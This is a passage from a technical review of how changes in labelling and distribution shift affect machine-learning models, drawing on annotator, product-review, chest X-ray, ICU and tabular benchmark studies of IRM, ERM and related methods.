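Suppose two equally common groups of annotators give opposite labels to every sentence, each with 90% consistency. A domain-agnostic predictor is wrong half the time whatever it predicts, while a predictor given the group is wrong only 10% of the time, so the actual gap in error is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Here γ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and ε is 0.5 because two randomly chosen annotators come from different groups half the time. The bound is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.2, half the actual gap.

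The bound is closer to the actual gap when the dissenting group is small. If the group makes up 5% of annotators, ε is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the bound is 0.038. The actual gap is 0.04, since the domain-agnostic predictor's error rises only from 10% to 14%. But the 14% is an average over all annotators, and the predictor is wrong 90% of the time for the small group.

The theorem also shows which changes of supervision do not harm yes-or-no answers. When annotators flip labels at different rates below one half, the most likely label for a given digit stays the same. If the digit is the only input, ε is zero and knowing the annotator cannot reduce the error rate. But a new threshold reverses the best answer for the disputed films. Both changes violate IRM's condition, although only the second requires a different decision.

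The advantage of domain-informed prediction depends on how informative the metadata are. If they identify the annotator's group correctly only 80% of the time, the best prediction is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The error is then 26%, roughly midway between 10% and 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled inputs from the new domain can serve as metadata. For example, a reviewer's other texts may indicate how that person rates products. This cannot work if both groups label the same mix of sentences, because the sentences then provide no information about the group.

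The error in the theorem is also measured against the recorded labels. Where labels express opinions, the developer may want to predict each group's labels. But if one group is mistaken about a medical fact, a domain-informed predictor that achieves the lowest error will reproduce the mistake.

### When label frequencies differ

A change of supervision often changes how common each recorded label is, even if the true target is as common as before. Plain feature matching then causes errors, because it forces a classifier to flag the same share of examples in every environment. If the recorded positive rates in two environments are 50% and 70%, the classifier's error rates in the two must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

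The lower bound from Zhao and colleagues also covers partly matched features. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, restate it as

sum of the two error rates ≥ ½ · (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)².

The lower limit on error applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. Matching the features more closely brings their distributions together and so raises the minimum error. For the two hospitals with different thresholds, the films already have the same distribution, so the limit applies even to a model that uses the whole film.

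Matching features within each label avoids this conflict, but Luo and Ren prove that when label frequencies differ, it can be combined with plain matching only if the representation loses information about the label. If pneumonia films look the same at two hospitals but make up 10% of films at one and 30% at the other, the overall mix of films must differ. They also point out that no transformation of the inputs can change how common the labels are. Matching within each label therefore allows perfect prediction in both environments only if the features of different labels do not overlap.

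Luo and Ren conclude that conditional matching is necessary for IRM too, but their proof assumes that label distributions differ at least as much as feature distributions. That assumption can be false when the inputs cause the label. In Wang and Veitch's experiment in which shape determined the label, label frequencies differed less between environments than shape frequencies did, and IRM's condition held even though conditional matching failed.

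For ordinary label shift, the remedy combines conditional matching with reweighting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* calls the underlying assumption generalised label shift, meaning that some representation has the same distribution within each label in both domains. The developer weights each training example by its label's frequency in the new domain divided by that label's frequency in the old one. If pneumonia rises from 10% to 30%, pneumonia films get a weight of 3 and clear films a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Luo and Ren prove that with perfect matching and the right weights, the risk on the reweighted training data equals the risk in the new domain.

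In domain adaptation, developers must estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled data. This works when sick patients become more common, because more films then look like pneumonia. It fails when the new hospital has the same mix of patients but a lower threshold for recording pneumonia. The new hospital labels more films as pneumonia, but the distribution of films is the same, so the estimated frequencies don't change and every weight stays at 1.

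## What happens when annotators, reviewers or hospitals label differently?

Data from annotators, product reviewers and hospitals show how often labelling differs and how much accuracy a model can gain from information about who assigned the label.

### Annotators who disagree about the same sentence

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether software that scores text as positive or negative is biased against old age. They took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". Across 15 tools, the altered sentences were 66% more likely to receive a positive score. One tool was trained on tweets that a program had labelled by their emoticons. For a dataset from the same project, people relabelled some of those tweets on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

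Zhu and colleagues used this dataset to compare training methods, treating each annotator as an environment. In the training set, 1,481 annotators gave 59,235 ratings. In the test set, 878 annotators gave 1,419 ratings to sentences from blogs. Four or five people rated each sentence, and the disagreement rate was about 40%. For example, two of five annotators rated "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life" very positive, two rated it somewhat positive and one rated it very negative, so a model that sees only the text can match at most two of the five ratings.

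A similar limit applies to the whole dataset. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, counted how many different labels each text received. About 6% of texts received the same label from everyone, while 48% received two different labels, 40% three and 6% four. Each text had at most five raters, so a single answer can match at most 80% of the ratings for a text with two labels, 60% with three and 40% with four. Even a text-only predictor that had seen every rating could therefore be right at most about 71% of the time.

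Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with several methods. Domain-informed ERM takes the annotator's demographic profile as text alongside the sentence. D3G trains a separate output layer for each training domain and uses the profile to weight the layers. The table also includes results from Deng and colleagues for two other methods. The first always predicts the annotator's most common label, regardless of the sentence. The second is a version of BERT that learns a numerical representation of each annotator and of that person's past labels.

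| Method | Information used at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Sentence | 48.1% |
| CORAL | Sentence | 48.4% |
| Group DRO | Sentence | 49.1% |
| Pooled ERM | Sentence | 49.1% |
| Annotator's most common label | Annotator's identity | 49.5% |
| D3G | Sentence and profile | 54.2% |
| Annotator representations | Sentence, identity and past labels | 64.6% |
| Domain-informed ERM | Sentence and profile | 90.5% |

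The four text-only methods scored within one percentage point of each other, and IRM's score varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The invariance penalties therefore brought no benefit, which fits the theoretical limit on domain-agnostic predictors. They also did little harm, unlike in the earlier example with unequal noise. This is a hard test for IRM because 1,481 annotators supplied only about 40 training ratings each, and a penalty computed from so few ratings is very noisy.

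In this dataset, the rule that predicts each annotator's most common label without using the sentence is as accurate as the text-only models, which are not given the annotator's identity. Always predicting the most common label overall is right only 37.5% of the time.

### Does the 90.5% apply to new annotators?

The annotators in the test set also appear in the training set. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Demographics* that the full dataset has 60,654 ratings from 1,481 annotators. Zhu and colleagues' training and test sets together contain exactly that many ratings, and the training set alone includes 1,481 annotators, so it must include everyone in the test set. Deng and colleagues also say that the two sets share annotators. The experiment therefore measures how well a model predicts new ratings from people whose other ratings it has seen, which is easier than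 domain generalisation.

The profile also comes close to identifying each person. It has twelve fields, including age, race, income, education, region, politics and living situation. Orlikowski and colleagues used four of them (age, gender, race and education), and the largest group sharing all four values had 86 members. If each of the other eight fields split that group evenly in two, independently of the rest, about 72% of its members would have a profile that nobody else in the group shared. Real fields are correlated, which lowers this share, but many have more than two values, which raises it.

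A fixed profile cannot contain more information about how a known annotator labels than that person's identity does. Yet the models that used identity reached 64.6% with BERT and 69.8% with a larger model, far below the 90.5% reached with profiles. Something else must explain the gap, such as the training procedure. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data, while Deng and colleagues trained for three at a lower learning rate. An accuracy of 90.5% is still remarkably high for exact matches on a five-point scale, and an independent replication would be valuable.

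A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides some evidence about what the model learned. They froze pretrained language models and trained only a small classifier on their numerical representations, with and without the profile.

| Frozen language model | Classifier | Sentence only | Sentence and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, tuned for sentiment | Linear | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| DistilBERT, tuned for sentiment | Small neural network | 55.1% | 78.5% |
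| Multilingual BERT, tuned for sentiment | Linear | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Multilingual BERT, tuned for sentiment | Small neural network | 53.9% | 83.4% |

If x represents the sentence and m the profile, a linear classifier gives each label k the score

w_k·x + v_k·m.

The profile's contribution, v_k·m, is the same for every sentence, so the classifier can learn that retired people give higher ratings on average, but not that they react differently to jokes about age. It also has too few adjustable weights to fit the separate habits of 1,481 people. Its gain of less than one point suggests that broad demographic tendencies help little in predicting ratings in this dataset.

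A neural network can combine the profile with the sentence and learn that a group reacts differently to certain texts. It can also identify individual annotators from their profiles and memorise how each one rates. Either ability could explain a gain of more than 20 points, but only the first would help with new annotators.

Orlikowski and colleagues distinguished the two by testing on new annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a more recent language model, on five rating tasks, including this dataset, with 30 runs per setting. When the test annotators also appeared in training, the four demographic attributes improved predictions slightly, and a unique ID number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. The attributes mainly helped with annotators who had a unique combination of attributes, and did not consistently help with those who had common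 profiles.

When the test annotators were new, the attributes and the IDs each gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone. This test covered 297 people for the sentiment task. Deng and colleagues similarly found that their learned representations lowered BERT's accuracy on new annotators from 43.9% to 37.9%.

The twelve-field profile might carry over to new people better than four attributes do, since it includes politics and other details. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite pattern, with demographic information improving predictions and annotator IDs making them worse than using the text alone. For the Díaz data, however, the evidence suggests that the model mostly uses the profile to identify individual annotators.

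This can still be useful when the same people keep supplying labels. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the predictions of models given annotator IDs also more closely matched the actual spread of ratings on contested texts. But the 90.5% figure does not estimate how well a demographic profile would predict a stranger's ratings.

### Reviewers the model has never seen

The Amazon reviews dataset in WILDS, a collection of realistic benchmarks, tests models on reviewers who are not in the training set. The model predicts the star rating of a product review, from one to five, from its text. Each reviewer is a separate environment. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others.

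The benchmark reports average and tenth-percentile accuracy, the latter being the level that one reviewer in ten falls below. Zhu and colleagues list scores from its public leaderboard, which use DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, but their own experiments use nomic-embed, which can read longer inputs. Only scores with the same base model give a fair comparison of methods.

| Base model | Method | Average accuracy | Tenth-percentile accuracy |
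|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Pooled ERM | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| DistilBERT | CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| DistilBERT | IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| DistilBERT | Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| nomic-embed | Pooled ERM | 72.2% | 55.1% |
| nomic-embed | D3G | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| nomic-embed | Domain-informed ERM | 73.4% | 56.4% |

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all do worse than ERM on both measures when the model is DistilBERT. Group DRO is designed to protect the worst-served environments, yet its tenth-percentile accuracy is almost a point below ERM's.

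Some reviewers are much harder to predict than others, and chance alone cannot explain the difference. The test set has an average of 75 reviews per person. If a model had the same 72% chance of being right about each review, whoever wrote it, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile would be about 65%. The actual figure is 54%.

One reason may be that people use the stars differently. Two customers could both write that a kettle "works fine", and one could give it five stars and the other three. But they could also be using the same words for different opinions, with the first customer delighted and the second only content. As with the pneumonia labels from two hospitals, the data alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

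Domain-informed ERM also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. This raised average accuracy by 1.2 points over pooled ERM on the same base model, a gain close to the 1.1-point variation in ERM's own score between runs. Tenth-percentile accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which amounts to one more correct prediction out of 75.

The gain is probably real, since Zhu and colleagues also saw average accuracy rise by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four comparisons with frozen language models. But it is much smaller than the 41-point gain on the sentiment data, which may be because the sentiment model recognised annotators whose ratings it had already seen. A new reviewer's unrated texts show how that person writes, but are only indirect evidence of how generously they give stars.

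### Hospitals that label chest X-rays differently

For chest X-rays, the same problem arises between institutions. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) studied models trained on four large public collections totalling more than 200,000 X-rays. They argue that models transfer poorly between these collections because the labels shift, not the images.

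Cohen and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from films with two independent sets of labels, because the images are identical. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released a collection of films with labels that a program extracted from radiology reports. Human readers later relabelled some of these films for Google and for a competition on the data science site Kaggle. Cohen and colleagues compared the labels using the F1 score, which is 100% when two sources mark exactly the same films as positive. If each source marks 100 films as positive but only ten are the same, the score is 10%.

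For pneumonia, the F1 score between the NIH labels and the new ones was only 10%. Much of this disagreement may come from different definitions. The Kaggle readers marked lung opacity, a cloudy area that can have many causes, and Cohen and colleagues counted those marks as pneumonia too. By that standard, 32% of the Kaggle films were positive, compared with about 0.5% of the NIH sample. The percentages come from different samples and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that "pneumonia" means different things in the two sets of labels.

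The Google and Kaggle labels agreed better on opacity, with an F1 score of 73%, but the three readers who produced the Google labels disagreed about opacity on 10% of films and about nodules and masses on 6%.

The labelling software seems to matter less. When two programs read the same reports from a Boston hospital, they disagreed in at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. Cohen and colleagues therefore blame differences between doctors, including their schools of thought and their views on what belongs in a report. But two programs can make the same mistakes. When a radiologist checked a subset of the reports, the F1 score for one finding was only 46%. *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (Pooch, Ballester and Barros, 2019) also cites a visual inspection of the NIH films, which estimated that their labels were 10–30% less accurate than originally reported.

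Pooch and colleagues trained the same type of network on each of four collections and tested each trained network on all four. The table shows the average AUC over eight labels. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive film a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. ChestX-ray14 comes from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain.

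| Trained on | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On every test set, the model trained on the same collection did best. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a labelling program, and a model trained on one and tested on the other scores only 0.04 below the model trained on the test collection. For a model trained on ChestX-ray14, which has its own labelling program, the gap is 0.12 on CheXpert and 0.09 on MIMIC-CXR. These results are consistent with labelling having an effect, but CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also have similar distributions of pixel brightness, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

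Cohen and colleagues found that performance on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs transferred well between collections. Performance on "infiltration" transferred worst, particularly between the NIH and Spanish films. They argue that if only the images had changed, one would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest gave very variable results. This suggests that the labels differed too, but a change of scanner could also affect findings unequally, for example by obscuring a small nodule more than an enlarged heart.

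A stricter threshold for recording a finding would not by itself explain poor transfer. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the films, so a model that ranks them correctly by severity has a perfect AUC whether the threshold is high or low. A large drop in AUC therefore suggests noisier labels, a different definition of the finding or a change in the images.

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often models trained on different collections made the same decision about an image. Some pairs of models agreed closely but scored badly against the recorded labels. One model in each of these pairs had been trained on labels from the test collection itself, so those labels are probably noisy or depend on information that is not in the image. Other pairs scored well but disagreed on many images, so two models can both score well on "pneumonia" without having learned the same concept.

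Their last experiment comes closest to testing IRM's condition. They trained one network on five sets of labels covering 18 findings, with shared features but a separate linear classifier for each of the 90 combinations. A penalty pulled the classifiers for the same finding towards each other. If those classifiers became identical, one could serve every hospital, as IRM requires. For masses, nodules, lung lesions, fibrosis and pleural thickening, they stayed apart despite the penalty.

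Cohen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the same features should lead to different predictions in different collections. But each classifier was trained only on films from its own collection. If those films look different enough, the classifiers can differ without disagreeing on any film that actually occurs.

The study gives reason to doubt that IRM's assumption holds for findings such as nodules. It did not test IRM or any similar method, so it does not measure how much accuracy IRM would lose if the assumption failed.

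The two X-ray studies disagree about whether to fine-tune a model on data from the hospital where it will be used. Pooch and colleagues suggest collecting a small dataset there and fine-tuning on it. Cohen and colleagues advise against this because the model would probably just learn the local labelling biases. They would instead name each prediction after its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia", and show clinicians the outputs of several models along with where each model came from. Which advice is better depends on whether the goal is to predict the hospital's records or to detect disease.

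## What happens when the link between inputs and labels changes over time or place?

In the annotator and X-ray studies, researchers knew which people or institutions had supplied the labels. When data come from different years or regions, the relation between inputs and labels can change without anyone recording why. The labelling or the world itself may have changed. One common kind of change in the world involves a variable missing from the data.

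Suppose a model uses age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among graduates in management jobs, 80% of fluent English speakers earn more than that, as do 40% of the others. In a state where 90% of these graduates are fluent, 76% of them earn more than $50,000. In a state where 20% are fluent, 48% do. The labels mean the same thing in both states and fluency has the same effect, but P(Y|X) differs because X does not include fluency. An invariant method cannot recover the stable relation, since no representation of X contains the missing variable.

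### Training on the past and testing on the future

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 training approaches on six tasks. Each model learned from earlier years and was tested on later ones. In the yearbook task, for example, models learned to infer gender from American high-school photos taken between 1930 and 1970 and were tested on photos from 1971 to 2013.

Invariant methods need separate environments, but a stream of data has no obvious boundaries. Yao and colleagues slid a window along the training period and treated the data in each window as an environment. With T time steps and a window of length L, this gives T − L + 1 environments. For example, ten years of data and a three-year window give eight environments. Neighbouring environments share two of their three years, so they differ little, which makes spurious features harder to detect. The hospital data have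 only two three-year blocks in the training period, so the invariant methods had at most two environments.

The table shows average scores. They are accuracies, except for hospital deaths, where the score is AUC as a percentage.

| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | IRM, later years | CORAL, later years | Group DRO, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
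| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| News category from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| Research field from preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 |

ERM's scores fell by 11.5 points on average, although the paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Yao and colleagues conclude that no existing approach is consistently more robust than ERM, which matches the results from DomainBed and WILDS. All three invariant or worst-case methods in the table beat ERM at predicting deaths, but ERM's score on that task had a standard deviation of about nine points across three runs, so their lead may be due to chance.

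On preprint titles, IRM scored ten points below ERM. Continuing to train the model as each new year's data arrived gave 50.3%, more than four points above ERM. If a relation drifts steadily in one direction, recent examples can be a better guide to the future than what all the years have in common. On satellite images, however, continued training scored ten points below ERM.

The cause of the drift is clearer for some tasks than for others. In the yearbook photos, fashions changed while the labels probably kept their meaning. Deaths are also hard to record inconsistently. The cause is less clear for the preprints, where Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was once typical of papers on computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Machine learning researchers may have started to write such papers, which would be a change in the world. But similar papers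 may also have moved from one category to another, which would be a change of supervision. Titles and categories alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. For the headlines, Yao and colleagues kept only the categories that appeared in every year. This removes the most obvious changes in labelling, but editors could still have applied the same category differently over time.

### Intensive-care records

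Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied patients from the same Boston hospital database that supplied Wild-Time's two hospital tasks. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, the models predicted four outcomes: death within seven days, a further stay of more than three days, sepsis within seven days, and invasive ventilation within 24 hours.

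They divided the patients into four groups by admission date: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. They trained models on the first three groups with ERM, IRM, Group DRO, CORAL and two other matching methods, then tested them on the 2017–2019 group. In a domain adaptation experiment, they also gave the matching methods unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients in the 2017–2019 group.

None of the special methods helped much. Some models did significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. The differences in AUC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050, though it is unclear from the abstract which sign favours the special methods. Tuning tended to select penalties too weak to have much effect on training, but stronger penalties did not improve performance either.

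Training on newer data made a clearer difference. Extending ERM's training data from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised its AUC in the final period by up to 0.049. A model trained on patients from the final period did better still, by up to 0.071.

Sepsis predictions deteriorated most, with AUC falling by 0.090. Guo and colleagues worked out what this drop would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis.

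| Training data and method | Test period | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016, ERM | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016 and unlabelled patients from 2017–2019, domain-adversarial training | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019, ERM | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues did not investigate why performance fell. They applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to every year's data, which rules out a switch to a new official definition as the cause. But they derived the labels from patients' records, so a change in which tests doctors order could still alter who appears to meet the criteria.

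Another possible explanation is that P(Y|X) drifts less when X contains more of what determines the outcome. The results for predicting death are consistent with this. In Wild-Time, ERM's AUC for death fell by 0.18, twice the largest drop in the study by Guo and colleagues. The Wild-Time models received only diagnosis and treatment codes, whereas Guo and colleagues' models also received laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements. However, the two studies also used different patients and prediction windows, so this is not a controlled comparison.

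Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) later tried to improve the inputs by pretraining, in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. They used Stanford records to train a network to predict the next day's medical codes in a patient's record from the codes of earlier days. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its representation of each patient. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on a long list of features showing which codes and abnormal results a patient's record contained.

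Both classifiers learned from admissions in 2009–2012. Their performance fell noticeably over time on two tasks, predicting long stays and predicting transfers to intensive care. After five to nine years, the pretrained model had lost an average of 3% of its AUC on these tasks, compared with 7% for the comparison model. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model lost more in 2017–2021, at 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Results for the accuracy of the predicted probabilities were mixed.

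Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces a more stable representation of the patient by capturing relations between codes. Their study came from a different hospital and did not include IRM or similar methods, so it is not a direct comparison. It does show that a model's performance can be made more stable over time without a penalty that compares environments.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

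When a model loses accuracy in a new place, the cause may be a change in the inputs, a change in how they relate to the labels, or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to divide the drop in accuracy between these two causes, using labelled data from both places.

Let P be the source distribution and Q the target distribution. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on labels from the source, and R_Q(x) its average loss on labels from the target. The method compares the two on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

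s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The total change in loss is then the sum of three differences:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle difference keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the labels, so it measures the effect of Y|X shift. The other two keep the relation between inputs and labels fixed and change the mix of inputs. In practice, a classifier that distinguishes source from target examples provides the weights needed to imitate S.

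For example, suppose 80% of people in the source state work full time and 20% part time, while the target state has the opposite mix. The shared distribution is then half and half. The model is wrong about 10% of full-time workers in both states, but about 20% of part-time workers in the source and 40% in the target. Its error is 12% in the source, 15% on the shared mix with source labels, 25% on the shared mix with target labels, and 34% in the target. Of the 22-point increase, the method attributes 10 points to Y|X shift and 12 to the change in inputs.

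This division is partly a convention. The method attributes 12 points of the rise in error to the inputs, but a change in the mix of workers alone would have raised the error by only 6 points, to 18%. The other 6 points arise because the target has more part-time workers, for whom the relation between inputs and labels has also changed. The percentages are therefore best read as rough guides.

### Which kind of shift is more common in tabular data?

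In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition in a benchmark called WhyShift. Its five datasets cover income, changes of address, public health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They tested 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations and examined seven shifts in detail. The last column in the table, R², measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across configurations, with 1 being a perfect fit.

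| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, in points | Share due to Y given X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
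| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues also looked at 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy dropped by more than eight points. They attribute most of the loss to Y|X shift in most of these pairs, though they give the share as 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. When Y|X shift dominates, high accuracy in the source is a poor guide to accuracy in the target.

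Most of this evidence compares places rather than times. The table includes only one shift over time, and changes in the inputs account for most of the loss there. Liu and colleagues also found that input shifts were prominent only in their temporal data. P(Y|X) therefore does not necessarily change much from one year to another.

The decomposition cannot show why P(Y|X) changed, but Liu and colleagues found a likely cause in one case. They searched for groups of people for whom models fitted to California and Puerto Rico gave different predictions. The groups included college-educated people in business and education jobs. They guessed that language mattered in such jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census data. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

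This is good evidence that a variable was missing, although proficiency in English may also be a proxy for other differences between the two places. The same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so a feature that makes a relation stable between one pair of places may not do so for another pair.

The other shifts are harder to explain. The standard for grading accident severity may differ between California and Oregon, but roads and traffic differ too. The income label means the same thing everywhere if the target is earning more than $50,000. If the label is a proxy for being well off, its meaning changes where living costs are lower, and the shift includes a change of supervision.

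The original WhyShift study tested Group DRO and similar robust methods, along with methods for imbalanced data and fairness, but not IRM or similar methods. The methods' rankings varied widely between shifts. The latest version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), expanded the benchmark to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Y|X shifts were still the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of base model and its settings mattered more than how the robust methods defined the worst case.

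In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods, including IRM, V-REx, CORAL and domain-adversarial training, on 15 tasks, ten of which had several training domains. No method consistently beat standard models built from many decision trees. Robust and domain generalisation methods tended to narrow the accuracy gap between old and new domains, but they did so by lowering accuracy in the old domains rather than raising it in the new ones.

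Gardner and colleagues found that the size of the gap correlated with changes in label frequencies, at about 0.7, but had no clear relation to their measure of Y|X shift. This seems to conflict with WhyShift, but part of the disagreement may come from terminology. Label shift usually comes with Y|X shift. WhyShift would count that Y|X shift, while TableShift's analysis would emphasise the change in label frequencies. The benchmarks also use different tasks, and Gardner and colleagues call their analysis of the causes exploratory.

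TableShift also contains tasks in which labelling could plausibly differ between domains. One predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with race as the domain. If people in one group see doctors less often, more of their cases will go undiagnosed, and the recorded label will be a less accurate measure of the disease for that group. The prevalence of diabetes and its risk factors may also differ. Labelling is less likely to differ in a task on lead in children's blood, because the label is based on a measured level.

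Time plays a larger role in newer tabular benchmarks. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes one, TabReD, whose creators argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal. They recommend splitting training and test data by date, particularly in industrial applications.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Invariant causal prediction suggests predicting outcomes in tabular data from their causes alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this strategy on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their relation to the outcome.

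For diabetes, they classed four of 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added others, such as obesity and exercise, that may influence diabetes but may also change because of it. Six more, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, in both the original and the new domain. Their accuracy also fell no more between domains than that of the causal models. Adding features caused by the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains, although in theory such features may be unstable. IRM and V-REx could be used in the eight tasks with enough training domains, where they typically performed about as well as standard models trained on the causal or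 arguably causal features.

*CAFE* (2026) reports more favourable results for causal information. Its method uses estimated causal relations to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. Under natural shifts in census data, including one from 2014 to 2018, its models kept 91–95% of their original F1 score, compared with 82–87% for models using the original features. This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the method builds new features instead of discarding all those that are not causes. The percentages measure how much of its original score each model kept, not how accurate it was in the new domain.

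Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict causal theory. They conclude that tabular data of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions that causes are stable and fully recorded, and that supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets on which the methods succeed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend the theory by examining three of the datasets where causal features did worst. Many features classed as causal, such as race in the income task and age in the insurance task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many of the other features it hardly changed. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were disturbing the relations. Either way, the experiment did not compare stable causes with unstable correlates, so the causal models'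 poor scores do not refute the theory.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with simulated data:

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise.

Let x be the causal feature and r a group of other features whose relation to the outcome has strength s. In training, s was 1. The model with all the features did better than the model with only x when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but worse when s changed to −1.

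The same equation shows how large a change must be before discarding r reduces the error. Suppose x and r are independent and average zero, and let V be the variance of b·r. With unlimited training data, the extra squared error in the new domain is (1 − s)²V for the model with all the features and s²V for the model with only x. The full model is therefore better whenever s is above one half, meaning that the unstable relation keeps more than half its strength.

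In these tabular tasks, the defence explains the poor scores but does not show developers how to improve them. Machlanski and colleagues identified the stable features from data that included the new domains, but a developer has to choose features before seeing those domains. In these three datasets, expert judgement about causes was a poor guide to which relations would stay the same.

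## Can a change of supervision be detected before deployment?

Shoeibi and colleagues, who introduced the term "supervision drift", propose an easy check in which developers compare how strongly each feature correlates with the label in different contexts, and distrust the model if the correlations change. The evidence comes from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that lowers a gene's activity by cutting its RNA.

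### The supervision-drift experiment

Nobody had directly measured how well the tool worked on each transcript (a distinct RNA copy made from a gene). Shoeibi and colleagues inferred it from sequencing data, which show how abundant each transcript is in a sample of cells. The samples came from two human cell lines, K562 and HEK293FT, two days after the tool was switched on, with another HEK293FT sample from Day 7.

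The examples were 251,955 transcripts, each with two features, its log abundance and its rank within the sample. The label was a score for the transcript's response, calculated from the difference between Day 7 and Day 2 in HEK293FT cells. Every test used these same labels.

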